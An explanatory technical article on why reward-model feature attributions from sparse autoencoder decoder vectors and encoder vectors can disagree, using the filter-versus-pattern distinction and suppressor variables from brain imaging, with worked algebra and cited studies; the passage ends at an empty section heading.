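# Why decoder-based and encoder-based attributions of reward to features can disagree

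## Reward models, sparse autoencoders and the ways to score a feature

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the response. Developers train chatbots to produce responses with higher rewards, so they want to know which properties of a text raise or lower the reward. One approach splits the model's internal activations into many "features", each ideally representing one recognisable property of text, and scores each feature by its influence on reward. Researchers compute these scores in several ways, and the scores for the same feature can differ in size, rank and even sign.

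Suppose that one feature represents invented citations. The vector it adds to the activations points clearly against the model's reward direction, so by that measure the feature lowers reward. But in a sample of a few thousand responses, those with invented citations get, on average, no lower a reward than the rest. Both results can be correct, because the first measures the effect of the feature's vector on reward and the second compares the average rewards of responses with and without invented citations. A short calculation later shows how both can hold in one model.

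### What a reward model computes

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes this procedure. If the reward model has learned to reward something people do not want, the language model will learn to produce it.

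The standard recipe, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r_c for the reward of the response that the judge chose and r_r for the reward of the one the judge rejected. The model puts the probability of that choice at

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r))

and training minimises −log P, averaged over all the comparisons. When the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. A lead of 2 for the chosen response gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a deficit of 2 gives a loss of 2.13.

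The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, covers this point under identifiability. Rafailov and colleagues show the version that matters for language models, that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best language model to train against the reward.

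A feature that fires equally on both responses, such as one for "the question is about medicine", adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cancels out of the comparison however large that amount is. Averages pooled across prompts can also mislead, because part of the spread in reward comes from prompt-level offsets that the loss does not constrain.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small linear layer, the head, that reads the activation at the last token. The activation h is a vector, 4,096 numbers long in the Llama-based reward models that Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined. The head computes

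r = w_r·h + b_r

where w_r is the reward direction, a fixed vector of weights, b_r is a constant, and the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. For two responses to one prompt the constant cancels, and the difference in reward is w_r·(h_c − h_r). Everything complicated happens earlier, in the layers that produce h; the last step is plain linear arithmetic. That is why Nadaf treats w_r as the natural axis for questions about what a reward model likes. Some models fit the scheme less well. ArmoRM, for one, has 19 separate objectives and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt, so it has no single reward direction unless one settles for an average.

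### Splitting an activation into features

The individual numbers in an activation seldom mean much on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activation space has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap is tolerable because any one text involves few of the concepts at a time.

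A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, in two steps:

f = σ(E h + c)

ĥ = D f + b_dec

Row i of the matrix E is the encoder vector e_i of feature i. The encoder takes the dot product of e_i and h, adds an offset c_i, and applies the function σ to get the feature's activity f_i, which is zero for nearly every feature on any given input. Column i of the matrix D is the feature's decoder vector d_i. The decoder multiplies each d_i by f_i and adds the results to a constant vector b_dec to get ĥ, an approximate copy of h. The difference h − ĥ is the reconstruction error, and training penalizes its squared length.

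Bricken and colleagues use ReLU for σ, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and they add a penalty on total activity so that few features fire. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, prefer TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. They point out that the penalty also shrinks the activity of features that should fire, and that TopK avoids this. With TopK, however, whether feature i fires depends on how strongly other features respond to the same input, so its encoder vector e_i alone does not determine when it fires. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. For a small reward model, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used 16,384 features, of which 64 fire at a time.

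A feature is a unit of the autoencoder, whereas a concept is the property of the text that people say the feature stands for. A concept can be present in a response without its feature activating. For example, the citation feature may not activate on an invented citation, because the autoencoder missed it or because a more specific feature activated instead.

Letting e_i and d_i differ helps when features overlap, although designers of ordinary autoencoders with one hidden layer often force them to be the same vector. Take two features in a plane, with decoder vectors d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8). If feature 1 used its own decoder vector as a detector, it would falsely read 0.6 whenever feature 2 alone was present at strength 1. The encoder vector e_1 = (1, −0.75) avoids this by tilting away from d_1. Its product with d_1 is still 1, but its product with d_2 is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

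In a trained autoencoder, Bricken and colleagues found three features for different kinds of base64 text (data written out as letters and digits) whose decoder vectors were similar but whose encoder vectors were less so. In a comment published with that paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explained that the encoder learns the best direction for detecting a feature with little interference from similar ones, while the decoder approximates the feature's true direction without having to account for interference. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that the two vectors would coincide if features did not overlap.

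Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, work out the general case. For a fixed set of active features, an ideal encoder vector has a dot product of 1 with its own decoder vector and 0 with the decoder vector of every other feature in the set. The ideal vector changes with the active set, but the autoencoder has one encoder for all sets, so it learns a compromise. An autoencoder with tied vectors has to reduce cross-talk in other ways, such as pushing the vectors of features that fire together towards right angles or using the offset c_i to cancel the average cross-talk. When Costa and Tolooshams untied the vectors in autoencoders for the small language model Pythia-160M, features that often fired strongly together kept overlapping decoder vectors while the encoder held the cross-talk near zero. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the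 transpose of the decoder, so any later difference in direction in their autoencoders comes from training.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat a feature as a pair of vectors, one that reads from the activations and one that writes into them. They observe that earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder vector alone.

### Four scores

If the autoencoder works on the same activations that the head reads, the two sets of equations combine:

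r = Σ f_i (w_r·d_i) + w_r·b_dec + b_r + w_r·(h − ĥ)

The sum runs over all features. Nadaf gives this decomposition as an approximation that omits the last term, the part of the reward that lies in the reconstruction error. Training keeps this error small overall, but not specifically along the reward direction, so the omitted term may not be negligible. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) proposes the more radical remedy of making the autoencoder part of the reward model, so that each reward traces back to a small number of features.

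Four quantities follow from these definitions.

| Score | Formula | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder score | w_r·d_i | The weights |
| Encoder projection | w_r·e_i | The weights |
| Reward slope | Cov(f_i, r) / Var(f_i) | A set of responses and their rewards |
| Contribution | f_i (w_r·d_i) | The weights and one response |

The decoder score is the change in reward per unit of the feature's activity. The encoder projection measures how much the feature's detector overlaps with the reward direction. The reward slope comes from regressing reward on this one feature's activity. The contribution is the part of one response's reward that passes through the feature.

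In the plane above, with a reward direction of (0, 1), feature 1 has a decoder score of 0 and an encoder projection of −0.75. Its activity adds nothing to reward, and its encoder projection is negative only because the encoder must avoid responding to a neighbouring feature that increases reward.

The size of some scores also depends on how the autoencoder's vectors are scaled. In a ReLU autoencoder, doubling d_i and halving both e_i and c_i leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because the feature's activation halves while each unit of activation adds twice as much to the reconstruction. The decoder score and the reward slope double, the encoder projection halves, and the contribution does not change. Bricken and colleagues remove this ambiguity by fixing every decoder vector at length 1. Without such a rule, a ranking of features by decoder score may partly reflect the lengths of their decoder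 vectors.

Published work uses both kinds of score. Nadaf calls the decoder score a feature's "reward alignment". Shi and colleagues instead sum each feature's activity on chosen responses and on rejected responses, then divide the difference between the two sums by their total plus a constant. This calculation doesn't use w_r or d_i. It is related to the reward slope but uses the human choice in place of the model's reward.

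### Three meanings of influence

"This feature influences reward" can mean that reward would change if the feature alone changed. At the last layer, the decoder score measures this exactly, because raising f_i by one while holding everything else fixed changes the reward by w_r·d_i. But autoencoders are often placed earlier. Shi and colleagues placed theirs three quarters of the way through the reward model, where the remaining layers can amplify, cancel or redirect what a feature adds to the activation. An experimenter then has to intervene to measure the feature's effect. Bricken and colleagues ablate a feature by subtracting f_i d_i from the activation and running the rest of the network, while steering adds a chosen vector. Nadaf warns that a component's contribution can differ from the effect of ablating it because the layers in between are not linear. Liu and Deng add that ablation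 removes what the decoder vector contributed, so it tests claims about d_i but is the wrong test for claims about e_i. Ablating a feature also differs from editing the text, since deleting an invented citation from a response changes many features at once.

The sentence can also mean that much of the reward on real responses passes through the feature. Contributions are the right measure of this, and they depend on how often the feature fires as much as on its decoder score. A feature with a decoder score of −3 that fires at strength 1 on one response in a thousand contributes −0.003 on average. A feature with a score of 0.1 that always fires at strength 1 contributes 0.1, which is over thirty times as large in magnitude, but it never affects a choice between two responses because it adds the same amount to both. For preferences, the useful quantity is the difference in contribution between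 two responses to the same prompt.

The reward slope measures how much higher or lower reward tends to be when a feature fires, so it includes the effects of whatever else tends to occur with the feature. For example, responses with invented citations may also be longer, more detailed and more confident. If the reward model scores those properties highly, they can offset the penalty for the citations. The slope then correctly describes which responses score well but is a poor guide to how the citation feature affects the score. Regressing differences in reward on differences in feature activity between responses to the same prompt removes the arbitrary offsets between prompts, but it doesn't remove the effects of these accompanying properties.

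The encoder projection, w_r·e_i, measures how a push towards higher reward would change the feature. Adding a small multiple t of the reward direction to the activation changes the feature's encoder output before σ by t times w_r·e_i. The questions above are about how the feature changes reward, so the projection doesn't answer any of them.

### Two fields, opposite words

Neuroscientists faced a closely related problem before sparse autoencoders came into use. Their solution applies here too, although they use "encoding" and "decoding" in the opposite sense. They distinguish forward models, which describe how underlying factors produce the recorded data, from backward models, which compute a variable of interest from the data. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* makes roughly this distinction and warns that interpreting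 the weights of backward models biologically can be badly misleading.

Neuroscientists call backward models decoders, which conflicts with how the word is used for sparse autoencoders. In *The Multivariate Temporal Response Function (mTRF) Toolbox*, a decoder is a set of weights that reconstructs a stimulus, such as speech, from recordings of the brain's response to it. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* uses the word the same way and contrasts decoders with "encoding models", which predict the brain's response from the stimulus. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder is the part that extracts a signal from the data. The decoder describes how each feature shows up in the activations, which neuroscientists would call encoding.

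The terms "filter" and "pattern" avoid the clash. A filter is a weight vector that extracts a signal from data, and a pattern is a vector that shows how a signal appears in the data. The encoder vector e_i is a filter, and the decoder vector d_i serves as a pattern. The reward direction w_r is also a filter, since it extracts the reward from the activation. The decoder score therefore applies a filter to a pattern, which gives the filter's output when the pattern is present. The encoder projection multiplies one filter by another. Interpreting that product requires knowing how the data vary, and a theorem from brain imaging shows how to use that knowledge to convert filters into patterns.

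## Filters and patterns in brain imaging

Neuroscientists often train a classifier to tell two mental states apart from brain recordings, for example imagined movements of the left hand and of the right. A linear classifier multiplies the reading of each channel by a weight and adds up the results. A channel may be an electrode on the scalp or a voxel, one small block of a brain scan. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that a brain map of these weights can misidentify the places that handle the task, because a channel with no trace of the signal can get a large weight and one that contains the signal can get a small weight. A surgeon who relied on the map might cut in the wrong place. The same weights are fine for a computer that reads a paralysed patient's brain activity to help them communicate,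 because only the accuracy of the output matters there.

### Why a channel without signal gets weight

The simplest example has two channels. Channel 1 records the signal of interest s together with a strong disturbance n, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records the disturbance alone:

x_1 = s + n

x_2 = n

Subtracting x_2 from x_1 gives s exactly, so the best classifier has weights 1 and −1. These weights are equal in magnitude, even though channel 2 contains no signal. One can conclude from them only that at least one channel contains the signal.

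Statisticians call a variable like x_2 a suppressor. It is unrelated to the target, but it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in a variable that is related. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure differs with age, so a model predicts the disease better if it corrects each patient's reading for age. The model therefore gives age a nonzero weight, although age alone would not help predict the disease.

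A suppressor can even get the largest weight. In another example, Haufe and colleagues draw the readings for two classes from Gaussian distributions. The class averages are 1.5 and −1.5 on channel 1, and zero for both classes on channel 2. Within each class, the variance is 1.02 on channel 1 and 0.15 on channel 2, and the covariance is −0.30. The class label has a correlation of 0.83 with channel 1 and 0.04 with channel 2. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

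The classifier computes x_1 + 2x_2. Channel 2 has the same average in both classes, so adding it leaves the gap between the class averages at 3. But the noise tends to push the two channels in opposite directions, so it partly cancels in the sum. The variance of the sum is 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42, less than half the variance of channel 1 alone.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the general formula. If the noise has standard deviation σ_1 in channel 1 and σ_2 in channel 2, with a correlation of c between them, the best weights satisfy

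w_2 / w_1 = −c σ_1 / σ_2

In the Gaussian example, c is about −0.77 and σ_1/σ_2 is about 2.6, which gives the ratio of 2. The formula doesn't include the strength of the signal. For a given correlation, the quieter channel 2 is, the more weight it needs to cancel the noise in channel 1, and this weight has no upper limit.

Channels can be points in time as well as places. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may use readings from before and after the stimulus, and it may give the earlier reading a large weight because it subtracts that reading as a baseline. Someone who interpreted the large weight as evidence of a response would wrongly conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus.

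### Converting a filter into a pattern

The classifier's weights are a filter, and the question of where a signal shows up is a question about its pattern. Haufe and colleagues connect the two by pairing a forward model (the first line) with a backward model (the second):

x = A ŝ + ε

ŝ = Wᵀ x

Here x holds the readings of M channels, and ŝ holds the K signals that the backward model extracts. Each column of W is the filter for one signal. Each column of A is that signal's pattern, which gives the strength and the sign with which every channel reflects it. The remainder ε is whatever the signals leave unexplained, and all the variables have an average of zero. Haufe and colleagues require ε to be uncorrelated with the extracted signals, so that A ŝ takes up everything in the data that varies linearly with them. They then prove that exactly one A goes with a given W:

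A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

Σ_x is the M × M covariance matrix of the channels, and Σ_ŝ⁻¹ is the inverse of the K × K covariance matrix of the extracted signals.

For a single signal the derivation is short. The forward model is x = a ŝ + ε. Multiply both sides by ŝ and average over the samples. The left side becomes the covariance of each channel with ŝ, and the right side becomes a Var(ŝ), because ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Since ŝ = w·x, the left side also equals Σ_x w. Therefore

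a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ) = Σ_x w / Var(ŝ)

Each entry of the pattern is thus the slope from regressing one channel on the extracted signal. In the Gaussian example, the variance of channel 1 over both classes is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27. With w = (1, 2), the product Σ_x w is (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0). The extracted signal also has variance 2.67, so dividing by it gives the pattern (1, 0). Channel 2 therefore has a zero entry in the pattern even though it has the larger filter weight.

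With several signals, the product of each filter with its own pattern is 1, and its product with every other pattern is 0. Costa and Tolooshams require the same of an ideal encoder vector. If there are as many signals as channels, these conditions alone determine the pattern matrix A, which is the inverse of Wᵀ. If there are fewer signals than channels, the conditions don't determine A, and recovering the patterns from the filters also requires knowing how the data vary.

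Haufe and colleagues conclude that one may read filter weights directly only if the signals are uncorrelated with one another and the channels are too, a condition that brain recordings hardly ever meet. Strictly speaking, uncorrelated channels guarantee only that a signal's filter and pattern agree in their zeros and signs, because the conversion still multiplies each weight by the variance of its channel. For the two vectors to point the same way in general, the channels must also have equal variances. (An individual filter that happens to be an eigenvector of Σ_x is proportional to its pattern in any case.)

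The theorem implies that, for a classifier fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the class label. Researchers can compute this covariance channel by channel without a classifier, so the classifier adds nothing to the map, although it predicts better than any single channel. The equivalence is not exact for classifiers with a penalty on their weights or a different loss. Researchers also can't use this shortcut when they don't know the signal in advance and need an algorithm to find it.

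### Simulated data and real recordings

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated data with a known signal pattern, using 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal's pattern had two patches of opposite sign, in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor had patches in the upper right corner and the upper left, where it overlapped the signal. The signal made up 10% of the data, the distractor 60% and random noise 30%. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples, each with its own noise covariance, trained logistic-regression classifiers on them, and correlated the resulting maps with the true pattern.

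| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Classifier weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Classifier weights, penalty that favours zeros (L1) | 0.65 |
| Classifier weights, penalty on squared size (L2) | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class label | 0.96–0.99 |
| Patterns computed from the classifier weights | 0.96–0.99 |

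All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. These weights were consistent enough across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. Collecting more data would not remove them, since the classifier needs them to cancel the distractor. The plain covariance did as well as the patterns, as expected from the least-squares result. The simulation is therefore better evidence against interpreting the weights directly than for the need to convert them to patterns. It was also designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

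The correct answer is unknown for real recordings, but for EEG (recordings from electrodes on the scalp) it can be partly checked, because electrical activity at one spot in the brain spreads through the head in a smooth and predictable way. Haufe and colleagues took five minutes of recordings from 59 electrodes on a person sitting with closed eyes. They extracted five components with a strong alpha rhythm (8 to 13 cycles a second) and searched for the single source in the brain that would best explain each component's filter map and pattern map. The map produced by the best source correlated with the actual map at 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns, but at only 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters. Every filter had its largest weights over the middle of the head, even though three of the five components came from the back of the brain.

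Haufe and colleagues' third dataset combined brain scans of an anaesthetised macaque with recordings from an electrode in its visual cortex. The filter and pattern agreed on the main points. Both were strongest near the electrode, at a delay of about five seconds and at high frequencies. The pattern was smoother and showed a later dip at about 15 seconds, which fits what is known about blood flow in the brain. They compared the filter and pattern by eye, so this is weaker evidence than the EEG result.

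The conversion has since become routine. The tutorial *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson, 2016) includes it among the extensions of standard brain decoding. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) applied it to magnetic recordings from 28 people. They kept only the absolute values of the patterns because the signs can depend on how the researcher codes the classes, on penalties and on correlations between sources. Dropping the signs is sensible for locating a signal, but it removes the information needed to tell whether a feature raises or lowers an output.

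### When patterns mislead

A pattern corresponds to the signal the filter extracts, which may not be the signal the researcher has in mind. If the filter lets noise through, channels that contain only noise will also appear in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking the classifier's accuracy before deciding whether to interpret its pattern.

A heavy L2 penalty on the weights can make the filter look closer to the truth while making the pattern slightly worse. As the penalty grows, the direction of the filter approaches the difference between the class averages. In the Gaussian example, that direction is (1, 0), so the filter gives channel 2 no weight, which happens to look right. But the extracted signal is now just channel 1 with all its noise, and because that noise also appears in channel 2, the pattern becomes (1, −0.09).

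A penalty that favours zeros doesn't solve the problem either. In the heartbeat example, the signal is in one channel, but a filter needs weights on both to extract it. A filter with few nonzero weights may also extract a signal that appears in many channels. Haufe and colleagues don't advise against penalties, because a penalty often improves extraction when there is little data. They suggest putting the penalty on the pattern if researchers believe the signal is in only a few places.

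Patterns also can't separate brain processes that rise and fall together, so the pattern of one will include the channels of the other. Haufe and colleagues reply that those channels are statistically related to the process under study, whereas a filter can have large weights on channels unrelated to anything of interest. This is a fair defence of patterns over filters, but the resulting map still mixes two processes, and the researcher can't tell that from the data alone.

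Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) argue more generally, in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, that weights are hard to interpret in both kinds of model. In an encoding model, which predicts the brain's response from the stimulus, the weight of a stimulus feature depends on which other features are in the model. For example, if a voxel responds only to faces and the model's features describe everything except faces, any features that together track the settings in which faces appear will get large weights. Also, when two predictors contain the same information, a penalty that favours zero weights may keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend interpreting only how accurately a model predicts, not its weights.

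This objection barely affects the patterns of Haufe and colleagues when there is only one signal, because each channel then has a single predictor. It does apply when there are several correlated signals, as with the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder. The factor Σ_ŝ⁻¹ then turns the conversion into a multiple regression of each channel on all the extracted signals, so the pattern of one signal can change when the researcher adds or removes another. The recommended remedy, which is to use accuracy, can show that a region contains some information, but not in which direction the activity changes, which is what a pattern is meant to show.

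Kriegeskorte and Douglas also warn against what they call the feature fallacy. Different sets of features can span the same space and predict the data equally well, so a model's success is not evidence for its particular features. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their theorem, which gives a unique pattern for each filter but can't show that the filters split the data into the right signals.

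### From brain recordings to neural networks

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) applied the distinction to image classifiers. It showed that several popular methods, which explain a network's output by tracing it back to the pixels, do not recover the signal in a linear model. In its toy example, the signal lies along (1, 0) and the distractor along (1, 1), and the best filter is (1, −1). If the distractor turns, the filter must turn with it to stay at right angles, whereas turning the signal changes only the filter's length or sign. The filter's direction therefore depends mainly on the distractor.

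PatternNet estimates a pattern for each neuron in a neural network from the covariance of the neuron's inputs with its output. It then runs the usual gradient calculation with these patterns in place of the weights. Many of these neurons pass on only positive values, so they need to cancel distractors only when they are active. PatternNet therefore estimates one pattern for inputs that activate the neuron and another for inputs that don't.

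Kindermans and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a widely used image network. They removed the estimated signal from each neuron's input and measured how much information about the neuron's output was left. Patterns removed far more of this information than weights did, and in the higher layers weights were not much better than random directions. They also blanked out patches of an image in order of supposed importance and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. It fell by far the fastest with the two-part patterns. The single pattern, which is the brain-imaging formula applied unchanged, did worse than the plain weights, so the idea carried over to networks with on–off behaviour only after the pattern was split in two.

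Researchers later examined which methods give credit to suppressors. Wilming and colleagues calculated the results exactly for the two-channel Gaussian model. The pattern gives the suppressor zero, and the gradient gives it the weight w_2. Setting w_2 to zero raises the average squared error by w_1² c² σ_1², and shuffling the values of channel 2 among the samples raises it by twice that amount, so both procedures count the suppressor as important whenever the noise is correlated. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports a similar result from experiments on a benchmark with known answers, where many popular attribution methods did poorly when suppressors were present. In the 2024 paper, Haufe and colleagues add that measuring how much performance drops when an input is removed cannot serve as a check on such methods, because removal has the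 same bias.

Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants to know. A developer discarding unneeded inputs should keep channel 2, because without it the classifier in the heartbeat example would output s + n. Someone who wants to know which channels contain the signal should not count channel 2. Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using the attribute to predict work performance or to remove the attribute's influence from the other inputs, and one cannot tell which from the weight alone.

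*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction between filters and patterns to directions inside a network, which is close to the case of reward models. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's activations that represents a human concept, such as a band-aid in a photograph of skin. Researchers usually train a linear classifier to separate activations with the concept from activations without it, then use the classifier's weights as the vector. Pahde and colleagues instead use the pattern, which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

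To test whether a concept affects the output, researchers multiply the concept's vector by the output's gradient, which has the same form as the decoder score. Pahde and colleagues tried this on a model with weights (1, −1) and a concept along (1, 1), so the correct effect was zero. The pattern gave zero at every angle of the distractor, but with the filter the apparent effect changed with the angle, even though the model and the concept stayed the same.

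Pahde and colleagues also trained image networks on data in which they controlled a concept, for example by stamping a date on some skin photographs. They defined the concept's true direction as the difference between an image's activations with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network, the pattern was closer to this direction than the classifier's weights were. Some of the pattern's advantage is built in, because the true direction is defined as a difference in activations. The weights were better at detecting which images contained the concept, and the researchers recommend filters for that purpose.

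Retraining gives a more independent test. Pahde and colleagues retrained each network with a penalty for using the direction of the date stamp, then measured the share of its attributed relevance that still fell on the stamp. In VGG-16, the share dropped from 0.62 to 0.26 when they used the pattern, but it dropped only to between 0.54 and 0.60 when they used four kinds of filter. In two other networks, the choice made little difference (0.28 against 0.29, and 0.52 against 0.55).

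A difference between averages includes everything that tends to accompany the concept. If most of the stamped photographs show melanomas, the vector will partly represent melanoma. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that, for this reason, researchers usually have to take all their examples from one class. This removes the influence of the class but not of other properties that accompany the concept.

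### Association and effect

A pattern shows which channels vary with a signal, but that is not enough to show a surgeon where it is safe to cut. A region may vary with the signal only because it receives the signal from elsewhere, and then cutting there need not damage the function. Haufe and colleagues suggest that interpretable methods might in extreme cases show a surgeon where it is safe to cut, but their theorem cannot support this. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) finds that the distinction between encoding and decoding models is not sufficient for causal conclusions, which also depend on whether the experiment is based on stimuli or on responses. Kriegeskorte and Douglas would ideally have experimenters control the neural activity itself and observe the effects.

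A filter describes effects on the classifier's output, not on the brain. In the heartbeat example, raising the recorded value of channel 2 by one while holding channel 1 fixed lowers the output by one. If the heartbeat itself grows stronger by one, both readings rise by one and their effects on the output cancel.

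## The algebra of decoder and encoder scores in a reward model

A reward model's head is a linear filter, like the classifiers in brain imaging, but it is applied to activations instead of electrode readings. A sparse autoencoder also describes the response as a list of feature activities, and the reward is close to a weighted sum of those activities too. Whether a vector is a filter or a pattern can therefore depend on whether we consider it in activation space or feature space, and this causes much of the disagreement between the decoder and encoder scores.

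### Splitting the reward exactly

Write ε = h − ĥ for the reconstruction error and α_i = w_r·d_i for the decoder score. The earlier split of the reward then becomes

r = Σ α_i f_i + w_r·b_dec + w_r·ε + b_r

The equation holds for every response, however well the autoencoder works. It would hold even for a dictionary of random vectors, with a large error term, so it is no evidence that the reward has been split into the right parts.

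Raising f_i alone by δ adds δ d_i to the activation and changes the reward by exactly δ α_i, however large δ is. This changes f_i in the sum above without rerunning the encoder. Running the edited activation through the encoder would change the input to feature j's detector by δ(e_j·d_i). Other features might then switch on or off, and the input to feature i's own detector would rise by δ only if e_i·d_i were 1. Rerunning the encoder would not change the reward, because h is the head's only input.

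Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply this split to a reward model that they reconstruct from a chatbot's behaviour, and they describe α_i as the feature's "universal contribution". Unlike Nadaf, they also deal with the error term. They train their autoencoder to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(w_r·h − w_r·ĥ)²

The second part equals λ(w_r·ε)², so it specifically penalises error along the reward direction. As *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, squared error allocates capacity by distance in activation space and does not measure whether a given target can still be predicted from the reconstruction. If 1% of the variance of the activations lies along the reward direction, an autoencoder can in principle reproduce the other 99% and miss all the variation in reward.

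### From decoder scores to reward slopes

The reward slope is β_i = Cov(f_i, r)/Var(f_i). To relate it to the decoder scores, substitute the split for r. The constants w_r·b_dec and b_r drop out, and the term α_i f_i contributes α_i Var(f_i) to the covariance. Dividing everything by Var(f_i) gives

β_i = α_i + Σ_{j≠i} α_j Cov(f_i, f_j)/Var(f_i) + Cov(f_i, w_r·ε)/Var(f_i)

The ratio Cov(f_i, f_j)/Var(f_i) is the slope from regressing f_j on f_i, or how much f_j changes on average with each extra unit of f_i. The reward slope is therefore the sum of feature i's own decoder score, the other features' decoder scores weighted by these ratios, and an error term. Econometricians call the second part omitted-variable bias, though it is a bias only when the slope is used to estimate α_i.

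The error term is zero in the ideal case where training has found the decoder vectors and the constant b_dec that minimise the average squared error for the given activities. These are then the coefficients of a least-squares regression of the activations on the activities, and the residuals of such a regression have no covariance with any predictor. A penalty on total activity prevents this. If the penalty shrinks a feature's activity by 0.1 whenever the feature fires, the error contains an extra 0.1 d_i on those responses only, which adds a little to the slope in the direction of α_i.

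Regressing reward on all the activities at once, instead of on one, would return the decoder scores if the error term is zero and no activity is a linear combination of the others. The difference between α_i and β_i is therefore the difference between a coefficient in a multiple regression and one in a simple regression. Running the multiple regression would take far more responses than features, but it is unnecessary because w_r and the decoder vectors already determine its coefficients.

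### Patterns in one space, a filter in the other

The same least-squares argument justifies treating d_i as a pattern. Haufe and colleagues obtain the same patterns by regressing the data on the extracted signals, and a fully trained decoder does this with the feature activities as the signals. So d_i shows how feature i appears in the data in activation space.

The decoder scores form a vector α = (α_1, α_2, …). Apart from the constants and the error, the reward is α·f, where f is the vector of feature activities. So α is a filter, a weight vector that extracts the reward from those activities. All the warnings about classifier weights apply to it. A feature can have a large decoder score because it cancels something in another feature, even if its own activity is unrelated to reward.

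The pattern corresponding to this filter is Σ_f α/Var(r), where Σ_f is the covariance matrix of the activities. If the error term vanishes, the pattern's entry for feature i is Cov(f_i, r)/Var(r), which has the same sign as the reward slope, Cov(f_i, r)/Var(f_i). Choosing decoder vectors over encoder vectors determines which vector to use in activation space, but the resulting scores still form a filter in feature space.

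Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) discuss the first of these two levels in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They train networks not to rely on an unwanted concept, which requires a direction for the concept. If the activation moves by δv when the concept changes by δ, a linear readout with weights w changes by δ(w·v), so the concept has no effect on the output exactly when w·v = 0. The best linear detector of the concept is proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. Making w orthogonal to that vector still allows w·v to take any value.

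In a short remark on autoencoders, Fel and colleagues describe the encoder as a filter and the decoder as a pattern, and note that the two coincide only when the dictionary is orthogonal. As evidence that they differ in practice, they cite feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one does. The encoder vector, unlike the decoder vector, tilts away from co-occurring features. They conclude that one should use the decoder vector to specify what a network may rely on and the encoder vector to detect a concept.

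This supports w_r·d_i over w_r·e_i as a measure of effect, but the derivation assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate v. One experiment meets this condition by showing the same birds on two backgrounds. An autoencoder learns from ordinary text, where concepts tend to occur together, so d_i may not be the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes.

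### Real and invented citations

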